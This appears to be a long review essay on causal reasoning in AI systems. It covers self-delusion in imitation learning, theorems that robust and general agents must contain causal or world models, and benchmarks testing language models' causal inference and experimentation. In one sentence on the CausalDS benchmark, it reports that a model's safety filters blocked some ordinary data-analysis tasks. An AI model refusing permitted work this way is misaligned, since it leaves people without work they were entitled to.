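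On Corr2Cause, a set of puzzles with up to six variables, this raised the F1 score of the language model GLM-5.1 from 34.2 to 93.2 without further training, which suggests that breaking up the problem helps a great deal. The evidence for larger graphs is much weaker. A-CBO reached 83% accuracy on a new benchmark with 7 to 24 variables, compared with 52% for a smaller network trained on such puzzles. But every correct answer in that benchmark is no, so a program that always answered no would score 100%.

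A-CBO also doesn't carry out any interventions. It prompts a language model to predict what an intervention would do, and gives it only the original description. Roy and Parbhoo illustrate the method with a chain, A → B → C, and a fork, A ← B → C, which imply the same correlations and independences. If the variables are just letters, nothing in the description shows whether setting A would change C, and asking again can't help. The proof that A-CBO finds the right graph assumes that the answers are right more than half the time, which in this case means assuming the missing information is available. If the variables are meaningful, the answer might be in the model's training text, but then A-CBO extracts what people have already written, whereas an actual intervention would provide new information.

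### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A system that has learned to predict people can go wrong when it starts acting. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a paper from DeepMind, calls this problem self-delusion and illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. In the records used to train a network, the expert opens each box half the time and finds the prize every time. If the network then acts by imitating the expert, it picks a box at random and predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the true probability is one half.

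The network treats its own choice as if an informed expert had made it. The expert's choice was evidence about where the prize was, but the network's choice is not. Its action is an intervention, so it should calculate

P(prize | do(box 1)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, box 1) × P(θ) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

where θ is the location of the prize. The mistake is to use P(θ | box 1), the probability of each location given that an expert opened box 1.

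The same thing could happen in the clinic. Suppose a network learns to imitate the doctors from records that omit severity. It recommends treatment for half of the patients, as the doctors did, but effectively at random. In the records, 80% of treated patients were severe cases, so after recommending treatment, the network will predict a 58% chance of recovery, as if the patient were probably a severe case. But only half of the patients it recommends for treatment are severe cases, and 70% of those treated will recover.

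Over many steps, such errors can reinforce themselves. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines, where the best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss cuts the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third of what they were. But if the imitator treats its own choice as an expert's, that choice multiplies the odds by six, so they double overall despite the loss. In three sample runs of 20 plays, an imitator that reasoned this way settled on the wrong machine twice. When it treated its choices as interventions, it settled on the best machine all three times.

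The same risk arises with language models because each token a model produces becomes part of the input for the next. When a person writes confidently that a restaurant serves a certain dish, that is some evidence that the writer has seen the menu. If the model invents such a statement and then treats it as something a person wrote, it will continue as if the dish were available. The danger is smaller when the rest of the input contains the relevant facts, because the model's own words then add little false evidence.

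Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to let the network choose an action during training and then ask the expert what they would have done at that point. The network learns to predict the expert's answer, while events continue from the network's own action. This requires an expert available throughout training. Recorded demonstrations alone can't show what would have happened after a different choice, and Ortega and colleagues considered the general problem unsolved in 2021.

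Lampinen and colleagues succeeded with recorded demonstrations because their expert began each task without knowing the causal graph, and its later choices depended only on experiments in the record. Records of a scientist investigating something unfamiliar are therefore safer to imitate than records of a doctor acting on knowledge that isn't in the record.

Reinforcement learning offers a more direct correction, because the network trains on the consequences of its own choices. If it opens boxes without knowing where the prize is, it will find a frog half the time and learn to expect that. In the clinic, it would learn that 70% of the patients it treated recovered. Because severity did not influence the network's choices, the ordinary conditional probability in these records is also the causal one. If developers mix these records with the doctors', they need to mark who made each decision,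 since the choice of treatment is evidence of severity only when a doctor made it.

This correction works only where the system can observe the results. A chatbot that gives medical advice, for instance, may never receive any data on what happened to the patient. Training on human ratings doesn't supply this information, because a rater can judge whether the advice sounds sensible without knowing whether it worked. Pearl told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning puts a machine at "level one and three-fourths" of his ladder. The machine can learn which of the actions it has tried works better, but he said it would need a causal model to infer the effect of an action it hasn't tried, or of two actions together.

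## Must a capable agent have a causal model in any case?

If Pearl is right that a machine needs a causal model to infer the effects of actions it hasn't tried, then a machine that copes with enough unfamiliar situations must have one, however it was trained. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two versions of this claim. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) covers agents that keep making good decisions when their environment changes. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that can pursue many goals in an environment that stays the same. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* calls the 2024 result a "selection theorem", a type of theorem meant to show that any agent selected for a certain ability must have a certain property.

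### Agents that cope with change

In Richens and Everitt's setting, an agent makes one decision, possibly after observing some variables. Its payoff depends on the decision and on the state of the world. Its regret is how far its average payoff falls short of the best possible. The decision must not affect the other variables that determine the payoff. Forecasting usually meets this condition, since a forecast of rain doesn't change the weather.

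Say an AI system at the clinic has to forecast whether a patient will recover, knowing nothing about that patient. It scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so it should forecast recovery whenever the chance of recovery is above one half. If 70% of patients recover and it forecasts that they won't, it scores 0.3 on average instead of 0.7. Its regret is the difference, 0.4.

The environment then changes, and the agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain. Richens and Everitt compare it to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment, and who must make good decisions there without experimenting first. They allow local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that ignores all the other variables, such as treating everybody or reversing every treatment decision. They exclude rules that make treatment depend on severity, because such a rule would be impossible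 to apply if treatment caused severity, so using it would presuppose part of the graph. They also allow changes that hide some of the agent's usual inputs, and random mixtures of local interventions.

Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent decides optimally under all these shifts, its decisions determine the causal graph and its probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff. If the agent has a small regret, its decisions determine an approximate model, which may omit weak arrows. The model's error grows in proportion to the regret.

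The theorem applies only when the best decision depends on the state of the world, since otherwise the agent could ignore that state. It also has rare exceptions, such as a variable that changes how widely an outcome varies but not its average, and so never changes the best decision. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions under any such shift.

### Reading the model off the agent's decisions

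An observer who knows the variables and the payoffs can work out the probabilities by mixing two shifts and finding the mixture at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose that with probability q the clinic treats everybody, and otherwise a disaster prevents anyone from recovering. The overall chance of recovery is then 0.7q, and the forecaster should predict recovery only if this is above 0.5, so it switches when q reaches 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The observer sees the switch at 0.71 and divides 0.5 by that number to get P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), which is about 70%.

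In the other graph that fits the clinic's records, treatment affects severity. Under that graph, the recovery rate would be 58% and an optimal forecaster would switch at 0.86. The table gives the recovery rates and switching points for this shift and two others. Where fewer than half of the patients recover, the observer mixes in a change that makes everyone recover.

| Shift | Severity affects treatment: recovery | Switch at q = | Treatment affects severity: recovery | Switch at q = |
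|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody treated | 70% | 0.71 | 58% | 0.86 |
| Everybody severe, doctors choose treatment | 46% | 0.93 | 40% | 0.83 |
| Everybody mild, doctors choose treatment | 74% | 0.68 | 80% | 0.63 |

To find the whole graph, the observer works backwards from the payoff. The observer first fixes both severity and treatment, in all four combinations, and gets recovery rates of 50%, 30%, 90% and 70%. The observer then makes everybody severe but leaves treatment to the doctors. If they treat a share t of the patients, the recovery rate is 0.5t + 0.3(1 − t). A switch at 0.93 implies a recovery rate of 46%, so t is 0.8. The same calculation for mild patients gives 0.2. Changing severity therefore changes treatment, so the graph has an arrow from severity to treatment. The observer learns all of this from the agent's yes-or-no forecasts about recovery, though the agent never reports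 anything about severity or treatment.

Regret makes the observer's estimate less precise. If the forecaster may score up to 0.02 below the best possible, it could switch slightly early or late, and the observer's estimate of the 70% could be anywhere from 69% to 71%. With a regret of up to 0.1, the range widens to 64% to 78% and overlaps with the range for the other graph, so this shift alone might no longer be enough to distinguish the two graphs.

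The result also limits what training can achieve. Since the clinic's table fits both graphs, training on it alone can't guarantee that a forecaster will switch at the right points. Richens and Everitt conclude that learning to cope with new environments implicitly requires causal discovery. If the data and assumptions aren't enough for causal discovery, no algorithm can guarantee robust decisions.

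### How much the theorem demands

Few real agents face such a wide range of shifts. The theorem requires good decisions when any variable takes any value, including variables the agent never observes, and under every mixture of such changes. If clinics differed only in their share of severe patients, the forecaster would need to know that 46% of severe patients and 74% of mild ones recover under the doctors' usual habits. It could forecast perfectly without knowing what the treatment does. Richens and Everitt expect agents robust to fewer shifts to still reveal some causal knowledge, but less than the full model.

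A sceptic might object that the theorem is circular, because having a causal model just means making good decisions after every possible intervention. Richens and colleagues partly concede this in their later paper, where they write that assuming low regret under interventions is tantamount to assuming a causal world model. Still, it was not obvious that decisions about one payoff would determine the mechanisms of all the variables behind it.

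An agent's decisions reveal only what matters to its payoff. If a patient's recovery affects the size of the bill, but the forecaster's score doesn't depend on bills, changing the billing system will never change a forecast. An agent can therefore be very robust at one task while having a causal model of only a small part of the world. The theorem also takes the variables as given, so it doesn't help with finding them in raw data such as images.

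A more serious restriction was that the agent's decision could not affect the environment, which excluded systems that choose treatments and almost all robots. Richens and Everitt expected the proof to extend to such cases, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. They proved that an agent whose actions change its environment, such as a factory robot that moves about and uses tools, must also have learned the causal model if it can adapt to distribution shifts. Their method extracts the model by querying an agent that always decides optimally, and it can use causal facts the investigator already knows. They also identified conditions under which one robust agent's decisions reveal the full model, which an investigator can then use to find the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

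### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues ask what an agent must know to pursue new goals when the environment doesn't change. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can see which one it is in. They also assume that each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model here is an estimate of those probabilities, written P(s′ | s, a), where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state.

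A goal is a sequence of steps, and its depth is the number of steps. Goals can also include alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to a given depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If δ = 0.1 and the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

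The extraction algorithm gives an agent a goal with two alternatives and infers from its choice which one it is more likely to achieve. Suppose a robot's attempts to grasp a wet glass succeed 70% of the time. An investigator tells it either to press the green button and then succeed at most k times in ten attempts, or to press the red button and then succeed more than k times. The robot can't influence how many attempts succeed, so it should press the button for the more likely result. With k = 6, the chance of at most six successes is 35%, so it should press red. With k = 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it should press green. The switch at seven out of ten gives an estimate of 0.7 for the success rate. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state produces the whole world model.

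A less reliable robot may switch at the wrong point, but only within limits. With a failure rate of up to 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, which would give an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. In general, the error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where p is the true probability and n is the maximum depth of the goals. The goal with ten attempts has a depth of 21, since each attempt takes two steps and pressing the button takes one.

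For the wet glass and a failure rate of 0.1, the limit is about 7 percentage points at depth 101 and 0.7 points at depth 10,001. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 needs a depth of 901 to reach the same 7 points. So even an unreliable agent must know its environment well if it has some guaranteed success at very long tasks. But it may know little about rare events, because for an outcome that occurs once in 1,000 attempts, the limit at depth 101 is nearly five times the outcome's probability.

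An agent that looks only one step ahead does not need a world model. It has to know which action is most likely to produce the desired state, but not the probability that each action will do so. Richens and colleagues proved that one cannot infer useful bounds on these probabilities from the choices of an optimal agent of this kind.

They also tried a simplified version of the algorithm on agents in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The algorithm still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

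### New goals require less causal knowledge than new environments

This kind of world model is partly causal, because it predicts the results of the agent's own actions. But Richens and colleagues point out that it need not include the causal relations between variables at the same time step.

Suppose an agent can open or close a valve in a sealed chamber with a barometer inside, and the state consists of the air pressure and the barometer's reading. To plan for any goal, the agent needs only the probability of each combination of pressure and reading after each action. Those probabilities are the same whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure, so an agent that had the causal direction backwards could achieve every goal as well as one that had it right. It would go wrong only if the environment changed. For example, if someone held the needle down, it would conclude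 that the pressure had fallen.

Together, the two theorems imply that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with new environments than to pursue new goals in a familiar one. An AI system that can do anything its users ask in one company's software may still lack the causal knowledge to cope when the company changes how the software works. Success on many kinds of tasks is therefore weaker evidence of a causal model than success across many kinds of changes.

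### Randomness, partial observation and memory

The theorem about goals originally covered only agents that never choose at random and can see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both restrictions. For the theorem to apply to an agent that chooses at random, the agent's failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to decide which button to press achieves at least half of the best possible success rate without knowing anything about the glass.

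The extension to partial observation is less impressive than it sounds, because it covers even an agent that observes nothing. The goals refer to the true state, so such an agent can reach them by moving at random for as long as it takes. It uses its knowledge only in the first choice between the two alternatives. Cifuentes notes that the agent can achieve a goal without realising it, and that the result may not hold if the agent must also be quick. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

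Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. Ten attempts at the glass can produce 1,024 different sequences of successes and failures, and the original goal treats each as a separate alternative. The new proof uses only two alternatives at a time, such as succeeding three times in a row or failing once. An optimal robot prefers the three successes, because 0.7³ = 0.343, which is more than 0.3. But it prefers one failure to four successes in a row, which have a probability of 0.24. From these two choices, we can infer that the true probability of success is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

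All these agents know which environment they are in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must work this out from experience. Suppose two buildings have identical junctions, but the exit is to the left in one and to the right in the other. An agent that does well in both must reach the junction with something in its memory that distinguishes the buildings. If the agent loses at least 10 points for a wrong turn and at most 1 point on average in each building, it can turn the wrong way at most 10% of the time. Anyone who could read its memory at the junction could then guess the building correctly at least 90% of the time.

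This doesn't mean that the memory contains a full model of either building. If the same turn works in both, the agent has no need to tell them apart. Yamin and colleagues proved that an investigator can decode what each action does from the memory if the memory also contains enough information to predict the value of each action for a set of specially chosen test goals.

### Recoverable does not mean readable

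A huge table could list the right forecast for every shift and every mixture of shifts at the clinic. It would contain only the words "recover" and "not recover", with no arrows and no entry for 70%. Yet an observer could calculate the graph and all the probabilities from it, as in the example above. The theorems show that an agent has a model in this sense. Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy and the causal model "informationally equivalent".

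An agent could meet this standard without storing anything that looks like a graph, and without consulting a model when it decides. Richens and colleagues say their proof establishes that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Finding out whether anything inside a network corresponds to the variables requires methods that examine the network itself.

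Their algorithm needs only the agent's choices, so it works even when the developer keeps the network's parameters secret. An extracted model could in principle help people check the agent's plans, but the number of queries grows very quickly as the world gets larger. The artificial world with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. A world described by 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion states, so it has about 10^18 probabilities for each action. Richens and colleagues leave finding methods that work at a larger scale to future research.

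### Networks that predict well without a coherent model

Experiments on trained networks may seem to contradict the theorems. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of start and end points 97% of the time. Almost all of its turns were legal, and the researchers could usually read the taxi's current location from the network's internal activity.

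Legal moves are weak evidence of a map, though. Vafa and colleagues give the example of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows, where the game ends only when the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. They therefore used a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same junction, and the taxis have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible from there. On this test, where 1 is perfect, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and a network trained on random journeys scored 0.50. The map the researchers reconstructed from the second network's directions included streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors don't explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to correct directions produced a map much closer to the real one.

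Forced detours exposed the weakness in the networks. With a 1% chance of a random detour at each step, the share of valid trips from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 8%. The training trips averaged about 40 steps, so at 1% per step roughly two-thirds of trips would have had no detour. This suggests that the network failed on almost every trip that did.

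*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in physics. The researchers trained a network on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy for a network that had learned Newton's mechanics, because the force follows from the masses and the distance, but the network's predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted the predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass and did not depend on distance. With a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search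 found the correct law every time.

Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead keep the information they need to predict the next move and lose much of the rest. A network trained further to reconstruct the board from the moves often produced a wrong board that had the same legal next moves as the real one.

These networks don't contradict the theorems, which apply only to agents that succeed across a wide range of changes or goals. The taxi network that knew only shortest routes succeeded at one task and failed when conditions changed, as one would expect of an agent without a good map. The network trained on random journeys was more robust, with 97% of its trips still valid when half of the steps were random detours. It was also much better at telling different situations apart. Its map was incoherent, but handling detours is still a narrow kind of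 robustness, far short of what the theorems require.

The orbit network also shows that "world model" has more than one meaning. Richens and colleagues use it to mean accurate probabilities for the next state, and a network that predicts orbits almost perfectly nearly has these for undisturbed planets. Vafa and colleagues looked for something more compact, a small set of quantities and a law that the network would reuse on new problems. Kepler, who described the orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them, had a model only in the first sense.

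These results show that excellent prediction and billions of tokens of data are not enough by themselves. The networks were fairly small, and each was trained from scratch on one kind of data, so the results don't show what a frontier language model has learned. *From Kepler to Newton*, a 2026 follow-up, examines why the orbit network did not learn gravitational forces. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a different kind of network recovered the law of gravity from orbits, after its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into the architecture.

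### What the theorems mean for the dispute

People who want to build in causal structure can cite the theorems as proof that a robust agent needs causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt say their result justifies causal representation learning. Richens and colleagues go further and argue that, since a general agent has to learn a world model anyway, developers have good reason to give it an explicit one, which would make planning and inspection easier. That may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, which doesn't show whether explicit models are easier to learn than implicit ones.

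People who expect causal understanding to emerge can reply that the theorems apply to any architecture and training method. If a general-purpose network is robust enough, it has the causal knowledge, and nobody had to build it in. Training across many varied environments also rewards a network for acquiring that knowledge, because it can't do well in all of them otherwise. But Richens and Everitt warn that this reward doesn't help if the training data don't identify the causal model.

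A language model with an attached causal engine counts as a single agent under the theorems, which apply whether the knowledge is in the network, in the graph or divided between them. The theorems do not show that any existing system has a causal model. Whether a system has one depends on how wide a range of changes it can handle, which only experiments can measure.

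## How well do current language models reason about cause and effect?

A tester could use the clinic example to examine four abilities in a language model. The first is recalling what people have written, which is all the model needs to do to say whether severity usually affects treatment or the reverse. The second is calculating what would happen if everybody had the treatment, given the graph and the recovery rates. The third is inferring what causes what from the records or a doctor's description. The fourth is discovering causes by choosing whom to treat and seeing who recovers.

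Studies from 2023 found that GPT-4 was excellent at recall but poor at calculation and inference. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) named two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which causes which. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time. In *CLadder*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2023) supplied a causal graph and probabilities and asked yes-or-no questions about them. GPT-4 got 62% right and GPT-3.5 got 52%, according to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), while guessing would get about 50%. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested 17 models on their new Corr2Cause puzzles, and the models did little better than chance.

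Few people now doubt that language models can recall causal facts. Pearl told The Peterman Post that he once thought nobody could fake causal understanding, because the number of answers to memorise grows super-exponentially with the number of variables. Language models avoid this problem, he said, because they "steal from the Internet". The more interesting tests therefore use problems whose answers nobody has published.

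### Calculating from a given causal model

CLadder's designers tried to keep models from answering from memory. Some of its questions contradict common sense, and others use randomly generated variables (*CRAwDAD*, 2025). Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions with the CLadder software for *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026). On these, recent reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, regularly scored over 90%.

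Clarke and colleagues doubt that causal reasoning explains these scores. Their random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, scored 87% using superficial features of the questions. For many questions about a treatment's average effect, comparing the first two probabilities almost always gives the answer. Four open language models of different sizes started between 52% and 64%, and all passed 94% after training on 16,000 examples. Newer models may have learned the same patterns from copies of CLadder online.

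The researchers also deleted the graph, the background conditions or both. This made the questions unanswerable by formal causal reasoning, but the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The small drop is weaker evidence against causal reasoning than it looks, because if the first two probabilities usually indicate the right answer, a model that can reason would sensibly rely on them once the graph was gone. Stronger evidence comes from CounterBench, a newer test with similar questions, on which models that did well on CLadder did no better than chance. A harder version of CLadder would include many cases like the clinic, where the overall recovery rates suggest the wrong answer.

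Accuracy also falls as mechanisms become more complicated. In *MechReasoner* (2026), a set of 1,120 questions about simulated physical mechanisms, GPT-5.5 scored 60.9%, OpenAI's older o3 scored 32.2% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 16.9%. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by 20 to 75 percentage points from the simplest questions to the most complex, depending on the question type. The scoring is strict. On questions about what was necessary for an outcome, GPT-5.5 got 66% of the individual parts right but only 23% of the complete answers.

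### Caliper: the same problem without the familiar words

In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) tested how much models depend on familiar words. They replaced names such as "smoking" and "cancer" with X1 and X2 and left the graph, the probabilities and the correct answer unchanged. A model that used only the causal information would do equally well on both versions.

One of their examples, condensed here, concerns a drug, cholesterol and sisters.

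| | Original | With placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Patients not assigned the drug | 71% have low cholesterol, 48% have a sister | 71% have low X2, 48% "X3 a sister" |
| Patients assigned the drug | 76% have low cholesterol, 8% have a sister | 76% have low X2, 8% "X3 a sister" |
| Question | Will having a sister increase the chance of low cholesterol? | Will X3 a sister increase the chance of low X2? |
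| Answer from Qwen2.5-14B | No (99% confident) | Yes (55% confident) |

The correct answer is no. In this story, being assigned the drug changes whether a patient has a sister, and affects cholesterol only in that way. When the share of patients with sisters falls by 40 percentage points, the share with low cholesterol rises by 5. If the effect is the same for everyone, having a sister lowers the chance of low cholesterol by 5/40, or 12.5 percentage points. But a model could also answer the original question correctly just because sisters obviously don't improve anyone's cholesterol. The example is also flawed because the software replaced "having" instead of "sister", which made the sentence ungrammatical and left one of the familiar words in place.

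Yu and Zhou tested five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters and nine with 70 billion or more, including Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max. Besides CLadder, they used CRASS, a multiple-choice test of everyday counterfactuals, and e-CARE, a test of common-sense causes and effects. The table shows average accuracy before and after the change. The CLadder figures are for questions about interventions. On the other two tests, the smaller models' averages exclude one model that always gave the same answer.

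| | CLadder | CRASS | e-CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller models | 61.8% → 54.2% | 74.8% → 47.8% | 68.3% → 57.2% |
| Larger models | 64.2% → 57.5% | 91.6% → 62.0% | 81.1% → 63.0% |

The drops on CRASS and e-CARE are the largest, but they are the weakest evidence about the models' reasoning. In those tests the software replaced every noun with a placeholder such as X1, which removed information that even a perfect reasoner would need. For example, nobody can say what would have happened if an X1 had fallen on an X2 without knowing whether X1 is a hammer or a feather.

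The CLadder drop is better evidence, because the questions still contain everything needed for the calculation. The drop also varied by subject, as one would expect if the smaller models were using what they had read. They lost 21 points on stories about vaccines and 12 on stories about smoking, but gained 9 on stories about water. Yu and Zhou conclude that the placeholders don't simply make everything harder, because accuracy on questions about association didn't fall. But the smaller models had already averaged only 51% on those questions, about what guessing would give, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

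The basic test also evidently missed some of the models' ability. In the main experiments, each model had to answer immediately with a single word, which is a severe handicap in a problem that needs arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, lost only 3.2 points on CLadder, 15.7 on CRASS and 15.1 on e-CARE, although about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. After seeing five worked examples, Qwen2.5-14B scored 72% on the placeholder version, compared with 58% without them and 64% on the original questions.

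Yu and Zhou tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In *The Illusion of Causality in LLMs*, Akiba (2026) reports a similar pattern in a pilot study of one model, which reliably chose the right causal structure when the labels had meanings and often failed when they were codes. GPT-5.5 also did worse on Astorga and colleagues' nonsense-word problems than on their medical ones, but the problems themselves differed. Testing whether Caliper's result holds for the strongest closed models would require giving them the same pairs of questions and letting them reason. Other evidence suggests that their performance would drop less. For example, GPT-6 Astra has found causes among variables with random names, in experiments described below.

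### METER: causes in a written passage

In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested leading closed models, which newer ones have since replaced. They collected 4,145 short passages and wrote three five-option multiple-choice questions about each: one on the cause of an event, one on an intervention and one on a counterfactual. To limit reliance on memorized knowledge, they kept only pairs of events that advanced models did not label as causally linked without the passage.

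| | Cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

The models were nearly as good as people at finding a cause in the text but much worse at reasoning about changes to it. Li and colleagues sorted the wrong answers of two other models, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-4B, and found two main types of failure. When looking for a cause, the models often chose something true but irrelevant. If a car crashed because its brakes failed, a model might choose the fact that the car was on Main Street. On interventions and counterfactuals, the models more often chose options that contradicted the passage or had no support in it.

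Irrelevant facts remained a distraction on the harder questions. Based on the published percentages, Gemini 3 Flash chose an irrelevant fact about 190 times when looking for causes and about 230 times on counterfactuals, while its unsupported answers rose from about 120 to about 700. This fits measurements inside Qwen3-4B, where the relevant part of the passage had less influence on the chosen option in the harder questions. Repeating the relevant sentences in the prompt raised accuracy by 3 points on causes, 2.5 on interventions and 4.6 on counterfactuals.

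METER tests a narrower skill than the names of its three levels suggest. Most of its answers follow from a cause stated in the passage, so a model never has to decide whether a correlation is causal. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an AI model, drafted the questions and answers, and people edited and checked them. Free-form questions are no easier. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) scores open-ended answers on both the logic of the causal chain and the outcomes they cover. On its 100-point scale, GPT-5.5 got 64.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.1.

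### Knowing when the data give no answer

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder supplies everything needed for an answer, so it can't test whether a model recognises when the evidence doesn't support a causal claim. People who analyse data routinely have to make that judgment.

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested it directly, using newer closed models than METER did. Each task has an invented story, a table of data and a question, and the model can write and run programs. Sometimes the right response is to decline to answer. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation affects soil erosion. Soil permeability, which nobody recorded, affects both irrigation and erosion. The subsidy is what statisticians call an instrument, because it influences erosion only through irrigation. An instrument narrows the range of possible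 values for irrigation's average effect, but cannot determine the exact value without a further assumption, such as that irrigation affects every field equally.

All 12 models read the causal graph from the stories almost perfectly. Their most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect was identifiable when it wasn't, usually because the story contained an instrument. Models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. In the clinic, this would be like reporting a single recovery rate when, without severity records, the data are consistent with any rate from 29% to 79%.

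GPT-6 Astra did best on the yes-or-no and answer-or-decline tasks, getting 96% right in an exam modelled on real datasets and 90% in a harder one. Claude Fable 5.1 got 69% and 85%, though its safety filters blocked some tasks in the easier exam. Every model was overconfident about its numerical estimates, with 95% intervals that missed the true effect too often. In three-quarters of the misses, the estimate was accurate but the interval was too narrow.

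The strongest closed models can interpret a written description of causes and effects, and the best of them can usually identify which questions the data can answer. But the description still gives them the causal graph, so they don't have to infer it.

### Pearl's test: raw data and experiments

Pearl proposed a harder test to The Peterman Post. A system would receive raw data about patients, smoking and cancer instead of articles in which people have already interpreted the data. It would run some experiments and report what it finds, as an automated scientist would. He thinks language models can't do this without access to what people have written on the internet.

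Nobody can run this test exactly as described on a trained language model, because the model has already read about smoking and cancer. Researchers can approximate it by inventing a system whose variables have meaningless names. The model still knows from its reading how to design an experiment, but so does a human scientist. A stricter version would exclude all human writing, including writing about methods. Pearl's own comparison is with a baby who learns which toys make a noise by playing with them.

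*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can identify the direct causes of an outcome and estimate their effects. The model sees a list of randomly named variables and has a budget for observations and experiments. Suppose raising A by 1 raises B by 2, and raising B by 1 raises the outcome by 3. An experiment that raises A by 1 and leaves B free to change will show the outcome rising by 6, although A is not a direct cause. If the model holds B fixed while it changes A, the effect disappears.

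GPT-6 Astra found exactly the right set of direct causes every time, but the comparison apparently covered only 15 systems, so its true success rate could be as low as about 80%. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 93%, ahead of larger and more expensive models. Several other models hardly ever held the other variables fixed. Three of them began to do so when the researchers gave them a five-step procedure, and then found the right set 87%, 73% and 40% of the time.

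Most models had more trouble gathering evidence than interpreting it. When given data from properly controlled experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified all the direct causes in 14 of 15 systems. With the same amount of data from experiments that left the other variables free to vary, it succeeded in only 9. In one experiment, a budget 125 times as large raised success from 17% to 78%, but the model still rarely ran a controlled comparison.

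Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of all errors to experimental design, partly because their scoring counts a variable as untested if the model judged it only by statistical analysis of observations. Still, a textbook procedure that screens the variables and then tests each one while holding the others fixed found the right set in 299 of 300 trials on the normal budget. A careful program can therefore do what most of the models couldn't, at least in a world this simple. The relationships are all linear, and the model can observe every variable, whereas Pearl's patients would have unrecorded habits and genes.

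Older models did badly in a similar test with very small samples. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) gave each model an F1 score for the arrows it proposed. GPT-5.4 scored 22.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7%. A standard algorithm scored 42.7%, and random graphs scored 23.6%. Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better, at 36.1%, when it couldn't intervene. The models had to read tables of numbers and couldn't write programs, and the paper presents the results mainly as a check on the benchmark.

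A model can also predict well without finding the right causes, as the network trained on planetary orbits did. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models records of an imaginary crystal's properties and asked them to predict the frequency of a second crystal that obeyed the same hidden equations. With six variables and no experiments, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its causal graph scored only 0.47 out of 1. When it could also experiment, its prediction accuracy fell to 80% and its graph score rose to 0.80.

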